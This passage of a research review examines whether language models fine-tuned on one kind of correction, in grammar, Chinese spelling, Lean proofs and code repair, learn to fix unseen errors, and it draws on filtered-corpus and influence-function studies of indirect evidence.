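A model can fail on an unseen fix because it doesn't detect the error or because it detects the error but writes the wrong word. Mita and Yanaka distinguished the two cases by checking whether the model had changed anything at the place of the error. On the synthetic data, the model detected unseen errors of all five types but often put the wrong word in their place.

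Mita and Yanaka then added examples of one missing fix, "smile/smiles", to the training data and tested the model on sentences that needed it. $F_{0.5}$ was 44.16 with no examples, 48.14 with one and 58.77 with two. In one respect this is better evidence than the table, because the test cases stay the same while the training data changes. But it covers a single verb, and a gain of four points from one example could be chance. It also doesn't show that the model learned agreement, because the added examples contain the same fix that the test requires. The gain shows only that a model can apply a known fix in new sentences after seeing it once or twice. Mita and Yanaka recommended including one or two examples for each word, which is sensible if the model has to see the fix for every word in training.

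### A pretrained model and two examples

Shortly afterwards, a pretrained model gave a much more encouraging result. Nagata, Kimura and Hanawa (2021), in *Exploring the Capacity of a Large-scale Masked Language Model*, fine-tuned BERT to mark the wrong words in a sentence. BERT is pretrained to fill in hidden words using the words on both sides, so before fine-tuning it had been trained on a great deal of correct English but not on learners' mistakes.

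They made artificial errors by altering sentences from the *New York Times*. In one type, a preposition followed a verb that doesn't take one, as in "discuss about". The training errors used verbs such as "discuss", "attend" and "mention", while the test errors used others, such as "visit", "enter" and "marry". The training sets ranged from two to 1,024 sentences for each of five error types.

BERT began to recognise some of the errors with only two or four sentences per type. After examples like "discussed about" and "mention in", it could flag "visited in Atlanta". With eight sentences per type, it found more than half of the errors in which a preposition precedes the subject ("In the restaurant serves good food"), and 80% of its flags for that error were correct. It was slower to learn to recognise a missing preposition after a verb ("We agree it"). These results are averages over five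 training runs.

On real learners' essays, BERT's performance levelled off at 1,000 to 2,000 training sentences in the 2021 preprint by Nagata and colleagues, and at 1,000 to 3,000 in the version published in 2022, which covered more collections of essays. BERT needed only 5% to 10% of the training data to match a recurrent network, an older design without BERT's pretraining, that was trained on all of it. BERT performed badly when the researchers froze its weights and trained only an output layer on top, so fine-tuning had to change the model itself to make its knowledge of English usable.

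The figure of two examples applies to tidy artificial errors. When Nagata and colleagues tested the same models on real essays, the models performed worse and stopped improving at around eight training sentences per type. Sentences in real essays often contain several errors, and errors are rarer overall. The models generalised to verbs they hadn't been trained on, but they were still unreliable on ordinary writing.

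### How the two results fit together

BERT only had to flag errors. Mita and Yanaka's Transformer could also do that on synthetic data, so the two studies partly agree on detection. The Transformer failed when it had to choose the right word. Nagata and colleagues fairly point out that the errors in Mita and Yanaka's synthetic sentences were easy to locate. For example, adjectives used as adverbs almost always came at the end of the sentence. The error types in Nagata and colleagues' study were harder to spot, which makes BERT's success more impressive.

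The other difference is pretraining. BERT had already learned a lot about how English verbs behave and needed examples mainly to apply that knowledge to the task, whereas the Transformer had to learn the verbs and the task together.

Neither study tested a pretrained model on unseen errors. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did so in *Rethinking Masked Language Modeling for Chinese Spelling Correction*, using errors in which a writer has put one Chinese character in place of another. They fine-tuned BERT on corrected sentences and divided the test errors by whether the training data contained the same pair of wrong and right characters. BERT's $F_1$ score, which weights precision and recall equally, was 64.1 on known pairs and 6.3 on unseen pairs.

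So pretraining alone doesn't settle the matter, because BERT could often supply the right character too. When Wu and colleagues hid the wrong character from an untuned BERT and had it fill the gap, it scored 45.6 on the unseen pairs. The comparison favours the untuned model, which didn't have to find the error.

They explain the failure by splitting the decision in two. If $x_i$ is the character in position $i$, $x_{-i}$ the rest of the sentence and $y_i$ the correct character, then

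$$P(y_i \mid X) \propto P(y_i \mid x_{-i}) \cdot P(x_i \mid y_i, x_{-i}).$$

The first factor is how well a character fits the sentence, and the second is how likely a writer is to write $x_i$ when they mean $y_i$. A model can fit the second factor by memorising common pairs. Ordinary fine-tuning did this within a few hundred steps, after which the score stopped improving. In one example, the model had learned to change the words for "stiff" and "raw" to "sound". This led it to miss an unseen error in which "shadow" stood for "sound", and to change "stiff" to "sound" where "stiff" was correct.

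Wu and colleagues' remedy was to randomly hide 20% of the already correct characters during fine-tuning, so the model had to infer them from the rest of the sentence. They tested this on ECSpell, a dataset in which about 70% of the test pairs do not appear in the training data.

| Field | Training sentences | Ordinary fine-tuning: known pairs | Ordinary fine-tuning: unseen pairs | With hidden characters: known pairs | With hidden characters: unseen pairs |
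|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 1,960 | 68.4 | 10.0 | 84.9 | 65.9 |
| Medicine | 3,000 | 35.6 | 5.7 | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Official documents | 1,728 | 54.4 | 7.4 | 71.3 | 42.4 |

Both cases used the same corrections and the same pretrained model. This is probably the clearest evidence from language correction that the way a model trains on corrections can determine whether it learns specific fixes or something more general. The method can't supply missing knowledge, though. The model still failed to correct the drug name Lotensin, which it would have had to know already.

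### Larger models and error types absent from training

Larger models have since done well on unseen fixes of a known type. In *Chinese Spelling Correction as Rephrasing Language Model*, Liu, Wu and Zhao (2023) used LoRA to fine-tune Baichuan2, a model with 7 billion weights, on the same ECSpell collection. The model wrote out the whole corrected sentence instead of labelling each character with its replacement. It scored 86.0 in law, 73.2 in medicine and 82.6 in official documents, compared with 39.8, 22.3 and 25.0 for BERT with ordinary fine-tuning. The paper doesn't report known and unseen pairs separately, but Baichuan2 corrected 87.1% of the errors in law. Since most pairs are new, a model that handles only known pairs could hardly have done that.

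Model size isn't the main reason, because Liu and colleagues got even better scores from the original small BERT (91.2 in law) when they hid some characters and trained it to fill in a complete corrected sentence. Scores are lower on more varied everyday errors. In *C-LLM* (2024), a fine-tuned 14-billion-weight model averaged 57.5, compared with 44.5 for BERT and 52.6 for GPT-4.

All of these tests stay within one error type. Correcting a type that is absent from the training corrections is harder, and the evidence on it is thinner and less encouraging. *To Err Is Human, but Llamas Can Learn It Too* (2024) compared Estonian correction models trained on artificial errors with one trained on real errors. The models trained on artificial errors corrected far fewer mistakes in word order and missing punctuation, which were also scarcer in their training data. Word order was the easiest error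 type for Mita and Yanaka's model, so the Estonian models probably struggled with it more because of their training data than because of the error itself.

The most direct recent test is Ziulkova's (2025) master's thesis, *Automatic Error Correction of Bibliographic References in Academic Writing*, which fine-tuned models of about 200 million weights to correct citations according to one university department's rules. The training data covered 46 error types. The best English model scored an $F_{0.5}$ of 72.85 on real student sentences, but Ziulkova had used those sentences to help draw up the list of types. The best German model scored 47.50 on sentences that had not been used for the list and included new error types. In one sentence, the German model left an author's unnecessary first name in place. In another, it located a citation in the wrong form but deleted it instead of correcting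 it.

This is weak evidence about error types in general, because the German test had only 35 sentences and used a different model, and the score doesn't separate old types from new. A department's citation rules are also partly arbitrary, so pretraining can't help much with them. For example, a model couldn't learn from ordinary German text that this department lists sources alphabetically rather than by date.

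Common grammar is different, because a large model's pretraining text contains the correct forms many times. *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) found that fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and LLaMA succeeded and failed on nearly the same error types, with a rank correlation of 0.947. Both did well on articles, prepositions, agreement and spelling, but struggled where the right word depended on meaning. The paper attributes the strengths to patterns that are common in pretraining text. That is plausible, though some errors may be harder for any model. *Encode Errors* (2026) offers more direct support. It extracts a representation of a sentence's errors from a large model's internal activity, without further training, and uses it to find worked examples with similar errors to put in the prompt. These examples improved corrections in several languages,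 so the model must already have represented what the errors had in common.

Pretrained models also detect errors better than they correct them. *Grammatical Error Correction for Low-Resource Languages* (2024) tested models on a separate dataset for Zarma, a West African language with little written text. Gemma 2b detected 53.9% of the errors, but its suggested corrections were right only 26.5% of the time. It also wrongly flagged 18.2% of correct words. Even known fixes can fail in new sentences. Wang, Wang and colleagues report in *COCOGEC* that correction systems often do much worse when the text around an error changes slightly.

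Given the recent work, Mita and Yanaka's result is a poor guide to how a large pretrained model will handle an ordinary agreement error, but a better guide to how it will handle unfamiliar rules. No one appears to have repeated their experiment on a current large model, which is difficult for the same reason that they trained from scratch. Such a model's pretraining text almost certainly contains "she smiles" many times, whatever its corrections contain. To be sure that a construction is new to a model, researchers have to control its pretraining text as well as its corrections.

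## Grammar learned after direct examples are removed from pretraining

English speakers accept "a beautiful five days in Texas", although "a" normally goes with a singular noun and a number normally comes before an adjective. The construction is rare enough to remove from a model's training text, and Misra and Mahowald (2024) did so in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* to see whether the model would learn it anyway.

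Phrases like "a beautiful five days" and "a mere ten pages" are direct evidence for the construction that puts "a" and an adjective before a number and a plural noun. "A few days" is indirect evidence because it also joins "a" to a plural noun but isn't an example of the construction. If a model trained only on indirect evidence still accepts "an astonishing 200 pages", it can't have memorised the construction from examples.

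### Removing "a beautiful five days"

Misra and Mahowald used a corpus of 100 million words, roughly the amount of language a person might encounter while growing up. They found 2,448 sentences with the construction, or 0.02% of all sentences in the corpus. They removed these, repeated other sentences to keep the amount of text the same, and trained models from scratch.

The test used 2,027 phrases that human raters had found clearly acceptable and that didn't appear in the training text. Each phrase had four faulty versions, which for "a beautiful five days" would be "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". The model passed only if it scored the correct phrase above all four. The score was

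$$\frac{1}{|C|}\,\log\frac{p_m(C \mid \text{prefix})}{p_u(C)},$$

where $C$ is the phrase, $|C|$ its length, $p_m$ the probability the model gives it after the preceding words, and $p_u$ its probability based on word frequencies alone. Dividing by $p_u$ stops a phrase from winning just because its words are common.

Models trained on the full corpus passed about 70% of the time, and models that had never seen the construction passed 47% of the time. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, the probability of winning four coin flips in a row. But all four comparisons involve the same correct phrase, so a model that ranked the five versions at random would put the correct one first 20% of the time. Still, 47% is well above both figures.

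The search might have missed some examples, so the researchers tested whether a few leftovers could explain the result. They scrambled the word order of 300 of the phrases in the training text, more than they thought the search could have missed, and the models learned almost nothing about the scrambled order. Even when they scrambled all the phrases into an order like "five beautiful a days", the models passed the matching test only 37% of the time. The models learned the real construction better from no examples than they learned this artificial one from more than 2,000, so the rest of English must support the real one.

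To find out what that support was, Misra and Mahowald also removed related constructions, one kind at a time:

- Removing phrases like "the beautiful five days" made almost no difference, although they are the closest in wording.
- Removing phrases that treat a plural amount as a single thing, such as "a few days" or "five miles is a long way", made a large difference. Without this kind of evidence, unseen examples of the construction became 36.5% less likely on average.
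- Adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 14.6 times as often as numbers do. Removing sentences until the two were equally common also made a large difference.

Removing the same amount of unrelated text did less harm, so the loss of data wasn't the cause. The related constructions also mattered much less when the corpus still contained the construction itself.

A final experiment kept half of the direct examples. Models generally learned more when that half contained many different adjectives and nouns than when it repeated the same few. If corrections work the same way, a model should learn more from one import fix for each of 12 modules than from 12 import fixes for `json`.

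### Filtering the evidence for 15 constructions

Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) extended this approach in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize from Indirect Evidence*. They removed the direct evidence for 15 constructions, one at a time, from an 83-million-word Wikipedia corpus. They tested the retrained models on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical, such as "Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer" and the same sentence with "suffers". Removing the direct evidence generally had modest effects.

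For some constructions, however, including passives and the agreement of "this" or "those" with a noun, the filters removed only sentences that used words from the BLiMP tests. "Those products" stayed in the corpus because "products" isn't one of the test nouns. Success on these constructions shows that a model can apply a familiar structure to new words, much as it might import `csv` after seeing fixes that import `json`, but not that it can learn a structure it has never seen.

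### Invented words

In *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024), Oba, Oseki and colleagues added sentences with invented words to a 16-million-word Wikipedia corpus, rather than removing sentences from it. They repeated each added sentence up to 100 times and trained small models on the result. They then tested the models on seven kinds of grammatical knowledge. In one test, the model had to prefer "wug has devoted herself" to "wug has devoted himself".

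| Sentence added to the training text | Example | Result over the seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| The correct test sentence itself | "wug has devoted herself" | Accuracy generally rose with repetition |
| The same structure with other words | "wug is painting herself" | Slower but steady learning in four; failure in three |
| A different structure | "wug judges her work" | Little or no learning in most |

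This result is mixed, although Sindlinger and colleagues describe it as negative. The first row uses the test sentence itself, so memorisation could explain the success there. In the second row, the training sentence contains the construction being tested, which Misra and Mahowald would call direct evidence. Models learned from it in four of the seven tests. One of the three failures, on verbs that take an object, is hard to interpret because the models already chose correctly about 90% of the time without having seen the invented word.

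The experiment also requires a different kind of learning. To choose "herself", the model has to learn that this particular wug is female, and it could fail to do so even if it had mastered the grammar of reflexives.

In one case, more examples made the models worse. They were trained on sentences like "every lion hunts what no prey can wug", where "what" is the object of the invented verb "wug" but comes before it. The more often such sentences appeared in training, the less the models preferred "some trees wugged the car" to "some trees wugged". Oba and colleagues suggest that the models had learned from these sentences only that nothing follows "wug", not that it takes an object.

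The invented words in the main tests were artificial tokens without a plural ending. When Oba and colleagues added the usual "s" to the plural nouns, the accuracy of models that had never seen the words rose from 47.0% to 80.5% on the agreement of "this" and "these", and from 62.2% to 83.3% on subject-verb agreement. The models had learned a general pattern for plurals and could apply it to new words that ended in "s".

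### Could neighbouring words explain the successes?

Given the failures Oba and colleagues found, Sindlinger and colleagues ask whether the successes after filtering come from generalisation. Words that often occur together remain in the corpus after the construction is removed, and these might raise accuracy somewhat above chance. For example, "a beautiful" is common and "a five" is rare, so a model could reject "a five beautiful days" without knowing anything about the construction.

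A preference for common word pairs explains part of the result, since models did worse when Misra and Mahowald made adjectives and numbers equally common after "a". It can't explain all of it, because simple models that predict each word from only the one or three words before it scored 0% on the full test. Removing phrases like "a few days" from the training data also hardly affected these simple models, but it clearly affected the Transformers. Word-pair preference is a stronger objection to results on BLiMP, where guessing already scores 50% and a small preference could account for modest success.

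### Removing the indirect evidence

Dai and colleagues looked for the indirect evidence without guessing beforehand what it would be. They took the same 15 constructions and trained five models of about 67 million weights each on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. They then used influence functions to estimate how much each training sentence supported the model's preference for the grammatical sentence in a set of BLiMP pairs. After discarding the direct evidence, they removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that remained, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained.

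For every construction and every model, this lowered accuracy on other BLiMP pairs more than removing 60,000 matched random sentences did. Averaged over the five models, the extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points depending on the construction, with a median of about 12.

The effect was also specific. Removing the indirect evidence for a construction lowered scores on it by a median of 11.4 points and on any other by 0.3 points. Closely related constructions were affected more than unrelated ones. Scores for agreement with an adjective in between ("these gray books") and agreement without one each fell about 8 points when the indirect evidence for the other was removed.

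Accuracy barely changed for most constructions when Dai and colleagues removed the 60,000 non-direct sentences whose words best matched the test pairs, so shared vocabulary did not explain the models' accuracy. Shared structure mattered more. For the 11 constructions where they could measure it, the influential sentences met the structural conditions of the direct-evidence filter at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random ones. For instance, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" supported a preference for "themselves" in "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves". In both sentences, another noun comes between the reflexive and the plural subject it has to agree with.

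Some of this "indirect" evidence was the same construction with different words. Under the filters, which came from Patil and colleagues, "those products" counted as indirect evidence for agreement between "those" and a noun. For such constructions, the experiment shows that examples with some words help with other words, but it is weaker evidence of transfer between structures.

The largest losses should also be discounted somewhat. The 44.4-point loss was on sentences like "It's herself who Karen criticized", on which the original models scored 55.4%, barely better than guessing. After the removal they scored 6.3%, choosing the wrong sentence nearly every time. A model that could no longer tell right from wrong sentences would score about 50%, so the removal probably shifted a superficial preference that happened to affect scores on these sentences. The effect on well-learned grammar is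 clearer from the five constructions on which the original models scored above 90%, where the extra loss was between 3.2 and 11.7 points.

### Why removing direct examples did less harm

For each of the five constructions with at least 60,000 direct examples, Dai and colleagues also removed 60,000 of those examples at random. In all five, accuracy fell less than it did when they removed the indirect evidence.

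| Test sentence (correct/incorrect) | Share of direct examples removed | Accuracy after removing random sentences | After removing direct examples | After removing indirect evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A sketch of lights doesn't/don't appear" | 13% | 90.1 | 90.0 | 80.4 |
| "The dress/dresses crumples" | 21% | 93.1 | 92.3 | 89.9 |
| "No man has revealed more than/at least 5 forks" | 34% | 72.5 | 71.3 | 40.1 |
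| "Jeffrey's sons are insulted/smiled by Tina" | 57% | 86.6 | 84.0 | 80.8 |
| "Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer/suffers" | 87% | 76.5 | 69.1 | 64.2 |

The comparison is uneven because Dai and colleagues picked the indirect sentences for their influence but the direct ones at random, and in three of the five cases most of the direct examples stayed in the corpus. In the table, the harm from removing direct examples also rises steadily with the share removed, from 0.1 points at 13% to 7.4 at 87%. Five different constructions can't establish a trend, but one would expect this pattern if the remaining direct examples could largely substitute for those removed.

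Direct examples were over-represented among the most influential sentences. They made up 1.2% of the corpus but 14.9% of the top 60,000 for sentences such as "There aren't many lights darkening". They were never a majority, though, because most constructions have few direct examples and the corpus has many sentences that help a little. Patil and colleagues found that even removing all direct examples usually had modest effects, which suggests that interchangeable examples are not the full explanation and that models learn much of this grammar from other sentences.

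### Filtering up to 5.6 billion tokens

Sindlinger and colleagues ran a much larger test of the effect of direct evidence. They trained models with 125 million and 356 million parameters on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the target sentences for four constructions. The table gives the accuracy of models trained with the target sentences, then of those trained without them. Guessing would score 50%.

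| Construction and test pair | 68 million tokens | 1.3 billion tokens | 5.6 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives: "The boy hurt himself/herself" | 58.1 → 61.7 | 74.7 → 30.5 | 75.0 → 49.9 |
| Words that need a negation or similar context: "I'm not playing anymore"/"I'm playing anymore" | 34.0 → 18.0 | 73.0 → 46.0 | 86.0 → 54.0 |
| "There are" with a quantity: "There are few/all cars" | 91.7 → 68.5 | 98.1 → 93.4 | 98.1 → 91.3 |
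| Questions: "Which girls ran?"/"Which ran girls?" | 21.8 → 12.6 | 39.3 → 27.8 | 58.7 → 44.5 |

At the two larger sizes, removing the target sentences brought accuracy down to around chance or below for everything except "there are". Patil and colleagues found only modest effects, but Sindlinger and colleagues used much harsher filters. For reflexives and words like "anymore", they removed every sentence that contained the words. A model that has never seen "himself" has little basis for choosing it over "herself", however well it has learned the rest of English. The result therefore shows that these models needed to see the words, but not whether they needed to see them in the tested construction.

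The "there are" filter left words such as "few" and "all" in other sentences, which makes it closer to Misra and Mahowald's experiment. Accuracy stayed at 91.3%. This could be generalisation, but the filter caught only 78% of the target sentences in a sample checked by hand, and Sindlinger and colleagues think the missed sentences are the more likely reason. They trained one model per condition, so chance may account for some of the smaller differences, such as the gain on reflexives at 68 million tokens.

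They then checked whether influence scores identified the target sentences. For each test pair that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, they ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one. With the approximation that worked best for grammar, the construction appeared in 86% of the top ten sentences for "there are", 51% for words like "anymore", 50% for the questions and 30% for reflexives. A keyword search scored 100% on reflexives, so those target sentences weren't hard to find.

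Many of the other high-ranking sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could support "The boy hurt himself". Dai and colleagues found that removing this kind of sentence lowers accuracy, so a low share of target sentences doesn't by itself mean that the scores are wrong. But most of the high-ranking target sentences used the same word as the test. In the largest model, 96% of them did for reflexives and 79% for words like "anymore", which suggests that much of what the model learned from direct examples was tied to particular words.

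### What applies to corrections

These experiments make it plausible that corrections of one kind help with errors of another if the two share some structure. They also suggest that a removal experiment should remove more than the obvious category of corrections. If a model still adds missing imports after developers remove all the import fixes, it may have learned this from corrections that declare missing variables. Developers could test this with the method that Dai and colleagues used on sentences.

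The effect sizes don't apply to fine-tuning on a small set of corrections. Dai and colleagues removed 60,000 sentences at a time from the small corpus that was their models' only training data, whereas someone who fine-tunes on 40 corrections starts with a model already trained on an enormous amount of correct code.

The task also differs from error correction. The models trained on ordinary text, without pairs of errors and fixes, and were tested only on whether they gave the correct sentence in a pair a higher probability than the incorrect one. A model can pass without being able to find an error in a text or write the correction. The test also cannot reveal over-application, because every pair contains an incorrect sentence.

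How larger models would behave is also uncertain. Dai and colleagues cite one study that found training data affected small and large models in similar ways, and another that found the examples that influenced larger models shared fewer words with the test. If the second finding holds for corrections, a fix for a different module may help a large model more than results from these small models suggest.

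## Coding mistakes: whether training on one kind corrects another

No published study appears to have retrained a model without the missing-import fixes for some modules and then tested it on programs that need those modules, which would be the decisive experiment.

One likely reason is that engineers can deal with missing imports without any training. *Fixing Function-Level Code Generation Errors for Foundation Large Language Models* (2024) describes a simple rule that applies when a program stops with a `NameError`. The unknown name is looked up in a small database of common modules, and the import is added if there is a match. In one example, a model had used `hashlib` without importing it, and the program passed all its tests once the import was added. Kitsios and colleagues block invalid imports while the model is writing.

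Majdoub and colleagues cut library-related errors by 38.1% to 54.6% in five models by having the models consult current documentation before writing code and then checking the result. Documentation also supplies facts that aren't part of any error pattern. For example, GPT-5.2 imported `PyPDFLoader` from `langchain.document_loaders` after the library's developers had moved it to `langchain_community.document_loaders`.

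Other coding studies do test whether corrections help with new cases, but the cases are new in different ways.

| What is new | Example after training on fixes that add `import json` | Could memorised fixes be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The program | A different task that also needs `json` | Yes, if the same fix applies |
| The project | Code from another company, with its own modules and habits | Only where the projects need the same fixes |
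| The model that made the error | A program by another model that forgot `json` | Yes, if both models make the same mistakes |
| The kind of error | A call to a method that doesn't exist | No |

### New programs: repairing proofs in Lean

Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, so it is always clear whether a repaired proof compiles. In *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) made 260,125 faulty proofs by damaging 39,492 correct ones. In some, they replaced a theorem with a similar one, or a tactic (a command that carries out a proof step) with a related one. In others, they deleted one line, or everything after a certain line, and had the language model DeepSeek-V3 fill the gap. They kept only the versions that failed to compile.

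They then used LoRA to fine-tune three models on all four kinds of damage together. Each model received the faulty proof, the compiler's error message and the state of the proof at that point, and had to write an explanation and a corrected proof. All faulty proofs of the same theorem went into the same data split, so a model couldn't repair a test proof by remembering the correct version from training.

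The smallest model, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen, repaired 1.1% of the test proofs before this training and 27.4% after it. The table shows the percentages for the other two models, which were already specialised in Lean proofs.

| Kind of damage | Training examples | Goedel 8B: untuned | Goedel 8B: tuned on all kinds | Goedel 8B: tuned on this kind only | Kimina 8B: untuned | Kimina 8B: tuned on all kinds | Kimina 8B: tuned on this kind only |
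|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tactic replaced | 59,688 | 19.6 | 41.7 | 46.5 | 17.3 | 38.9 | 47.2 |
| Theorem replaced | 148,362 | 12.7 | 36.8 | 37.0 | 7.9 | 34.1 | 37.0 |
| One line rewritten | 17,098 | 20.0 | 18.5 | 21.5 | 14.5 | 18.5 | 23.5 |
| Several lines rewritten | 23,879 | 19.4 | 20.8 | 22.9 | 13.9 | 14.6 | 21.5 |

Joint training helps a lot with replaced tactics and theorems but hardly at all with rewritten lines, probably because the replacements follow a procedure that a model can learn to reverse. For instance, Wang and colleagues chose each substitute tactic from a fixed group of similar ones, whereas DeepSeek could get a line wrong in many ways. The more than 200,000 corrections of replaced tactics and theorems available for joint training seem to have done little for rewritten lines. The test had only 200 proofs with one rewritten line, so a difference of three points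 there could be chance.

Wang and colleagues conclude that joint training teaches repair strategies that generalise across kinds of error. The table gives that conclusion little support, because the specialised models did better in all eight comparisons, though sometimes by very little. The comparison is somewhat unfair to joint training, however, because each run stopped after at most 15,000 steps of eight examples, or 120,000 examples. A jointly trained model therefore saw fewer than half of the 249,027 examples available, and usually fewer of each kind than a specialised model could see.

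Joint training can't show how a model handles an unseen kind of error, because the training data included all four kinds. Each test proof was for a new theorem but contained a kind of error the model had trained on. To test an unseen kind, one could train a model on three kinds and test it on the fourth, or take the model tuned only on replaced tactics and test it on replaced theorems. The published comparison scores each specialised model only on the kind of error it was trained on.

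### New projects

Corrections from one software project might not help in another, since projects differ in their names, libraries and coding conventions. In *Automated Test Case Repair Using Language Models*, Saboor Yaraghi, Holden and colleagues (2024) examined this with tests that broke when developers changed the program. For example, a test of a bank account might fail because making a deposit now requires a currency, and the repair is to supply one.

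Researchers fine-tuned CodeT5+, a small code model, on 36,639 repairs from 59 Java projects. On later repairs from the same projects, it produced exactly the developers' fix in 66.1% of cases. Ten times, they picked six projects at random, retrained the model without them, and compared it on those six projects with the version trained on all 59. Each round was in effect a removal experiment that left out a group of projects instead of a group of corrections.

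On average, the model scored 4.87 percentage points lower without the projects' own repairs in its training data. In nine rounds the loss was between 0.2 and 6.1 points, but in the tenth the score fell from 55.8% to 34.3%. The amount of training data doesn't explain that drop, because the tenth round removed only 1,919 examples, while the score fell only 6.1 points in another round that removed 13,049. Repairing the six projects in the tenth round evidently required something the model didn't learn from the other 53. The small losses elsewhere are encouraging, although the projects are public, so CodeT5+ may have seen some of their code in pretraining.

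An earlier study, *Improving Automated Program Repair with Domain Adaptation* (Zirak and Hemmati, 2022), found larger and less regular losses when testing two repair systems on 611 bugs from 19 projects. For TFix, which corrects JavaScript, accuracy on new projects dropped by 11.82% in the large version and 1.47% in the small one. For the other system, which corrects Java, it dropped by 26.13% on short functions and 5.32% on longer ones. Further training on fixes from the new project raised the large TFix model's accuracy by 13.05%. The large model may have memorised more about its training projects, but two sizes are too few to tell.

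### Errors made by another model

If models make the same mistakes, training on corrections of one model's output should help correct another's. Yin, Ni and colleagues tested this in *Rectifier* (2024), using models that are now old. They had ChatGPT (a version of GPT-3.5), StarCoder, CodeGen and CodeLlama translate programs between C++, Java and Python, and corrected the faulty translations by hand. They then fine-tuned a 220-million-parameter CodeT5+ on the corrections for three of the models and tested it on the fourth model's errors.

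With CodeLlama as the fourth model, the corrector repaired 127 of 1,219 errors (10.4%), with rates ranging from 6.4% to 24.4% depending on the languages and the dataset. It did best on ChatGPT's errors, repairing 149 of 809 (18.4%), and worst on CodeGen's, repairing 173 of 1,977 (8.8%). Many of CodeGen's and StarCoder's errors were specific to that model, such as output that wasn't in the target language.

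Even these modest figures may overstate how well the corrections transferred. All four models translated the same source programs, so the corrector could have trained on a correct translation of the same program it later had to repair. A better test would hold out both the model and the program from training.

In one repair, the corrector added a missing import to a Java program written by CodeGen. The import was for `Scanner`, the standard tool for reading input. Programs of this sort use `Scanner` very often, so the corrector may well have learned that exact line from the other models' errors.

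Changing the model can also change the mix of errors. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) found that bugs introduced by people were more often logic errors, while those from gpt-oss-20b more often involved special cases and constraints, and those from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model more often involved types and library calls. When a corrector fails on another model's errors, those errors may therefore be of kinds that were rare in its training.

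### TFix: 52 error types together

*TFix* (Berabi, He and colleagues, 2021) introduced the JavaScript repair system that Zirak and Hemmati later tested on new projects. A linter, a program that looks for suspicious code without running it, had sorted the errors into 52 types. Berabi and colleagues fine-tuned T5, a model pretrained on ordinary text, on all 52 types together. The fine-tuned model removed the error in about 67% of cases, with higher precision than training on each type separately.

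This comparison can show that corrections of other error types help with a type the model has also trained on, but not that the model would correct a type without any examples of it. The public code, eth-sri's *TFix*, includes an experiment that fine-tunes a model on a single type, such as `guard-for-in` (a loop over an object's properties that lacks a check), and tests it on the same type. No study appears to have trained TFix on 51 types and tested it on the remaining one.

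Joint training helped TFix but not the Lean models, and the amount of data per type may explain the difference. *RAP-Gen* (2023) reports that TFix's most common error type has 16,166 examples and its rarest has ten. A model trained on only those ten must learn from them what a linter report looks like, how to write JavaScript and what to change. With joint training, it can also learn the first two from examples of the other 51 types. The smallest category of Lean proofs had 17,098 training examples, so a model specialised in one category had less to gain from the others.

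A future test on a withheld type would also have to account for the error message. TFix's input includes the name of the error type and the linter's message along with the code. For `guard-for-in`, the message is that the body of the loop should be wrapped in an `if` statement, which is more or less the fix. *RAP-Gen* reports that performance dropped when the input left out the type and message. A model could therefore correct an unseen type by following the message, without having learned anything about that type from the other corrections.

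*PyTy* (2024) moved further from the original errors by training TFix again on corrections of Python type errors, such as using text where the program needs a number. The paper describes this as transferring knowledge from JavaScript. The JavaScript training may have helped, but the model also trained on Python type errors, so this doesn't test it on a kind of error missing from its training either.

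### Training on one kind of invented name

Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) came closer to such a test in *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*. They worked on the small models that complete code in an editor, which fill a gap using the code before and after it. They looked at four things such a model can invent: a method that doesn't exist, a parameter that a function doesn't accept, an undefined variable, or an import of a package or name that doesn't exist. The last is a different fault from a missing import.

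They collected about 400,000 gaps from public code in eight languages. The developer's original text was the correct completion, and three models from the GPT-5 series wrote plausible but wrong completions of each kind. They built a balanced training set of nearly 100,000 examples from these completions and used it to fine-tune the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5-Coder.

The main test, Delulu, has 1,950 gaps to fill in code from seven programming languages. It is scored by exact match, the percentage of completions identical to the developer's text apart from spacing. Averaged over two test runs, the model's score rose from 42.8% to 61.4%. The next table gives results from single test runs, including those for models trained on one kind of error or on fewer examples.

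| Training data | Examples | Delulu | One-line Python gaps | Multi-line Python gaps | Library calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 42.9 | 40.2 | 16.1 | 53.9 |
| Invented methods | about 32,000 | 57.3 | 52.4 | 24.6 | 71.6 |
| Invented parameters | about 32,000 | 57.0 | 50.6 | 25.4 | 70.3 |
| Undefined variables | about 32,000 | 57.1 | 51.2 | 22.9 | 70.6 |
| Invented imports | about 32,000 | 25.5 | 55.5 | 0.8 | 15.8 |
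| All four kinds | 5,000 | 18.7 | 25.6 | 3.4 | 40.3 |
| All four kinds | 20,000 | 26.9 | 43.3 | 19.5 | 52.9 |
| All four kinds | 50,000 | 61.7 | 56.7 | 27.1 | 72.6 |
| All four kinds | about 100,000 | 61.7 | 57.3 | 22.9 | 72.6 |

The rows for methods, parameters and variables appear to be strong evidence of transfer. Delulu contains all four kinds of error in roughly equal numbers. If the methods-only model had matched the fully trained model on invented methods and stayed at its original level on everything else, it would have scored about 47%. It scored 57.3%, so it must have improved on other kinds too. Erfanian and colleagues attribute this to a lesson that applies to all the kinds of error, which is not to invent names.

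### Three labels for nearly the same data

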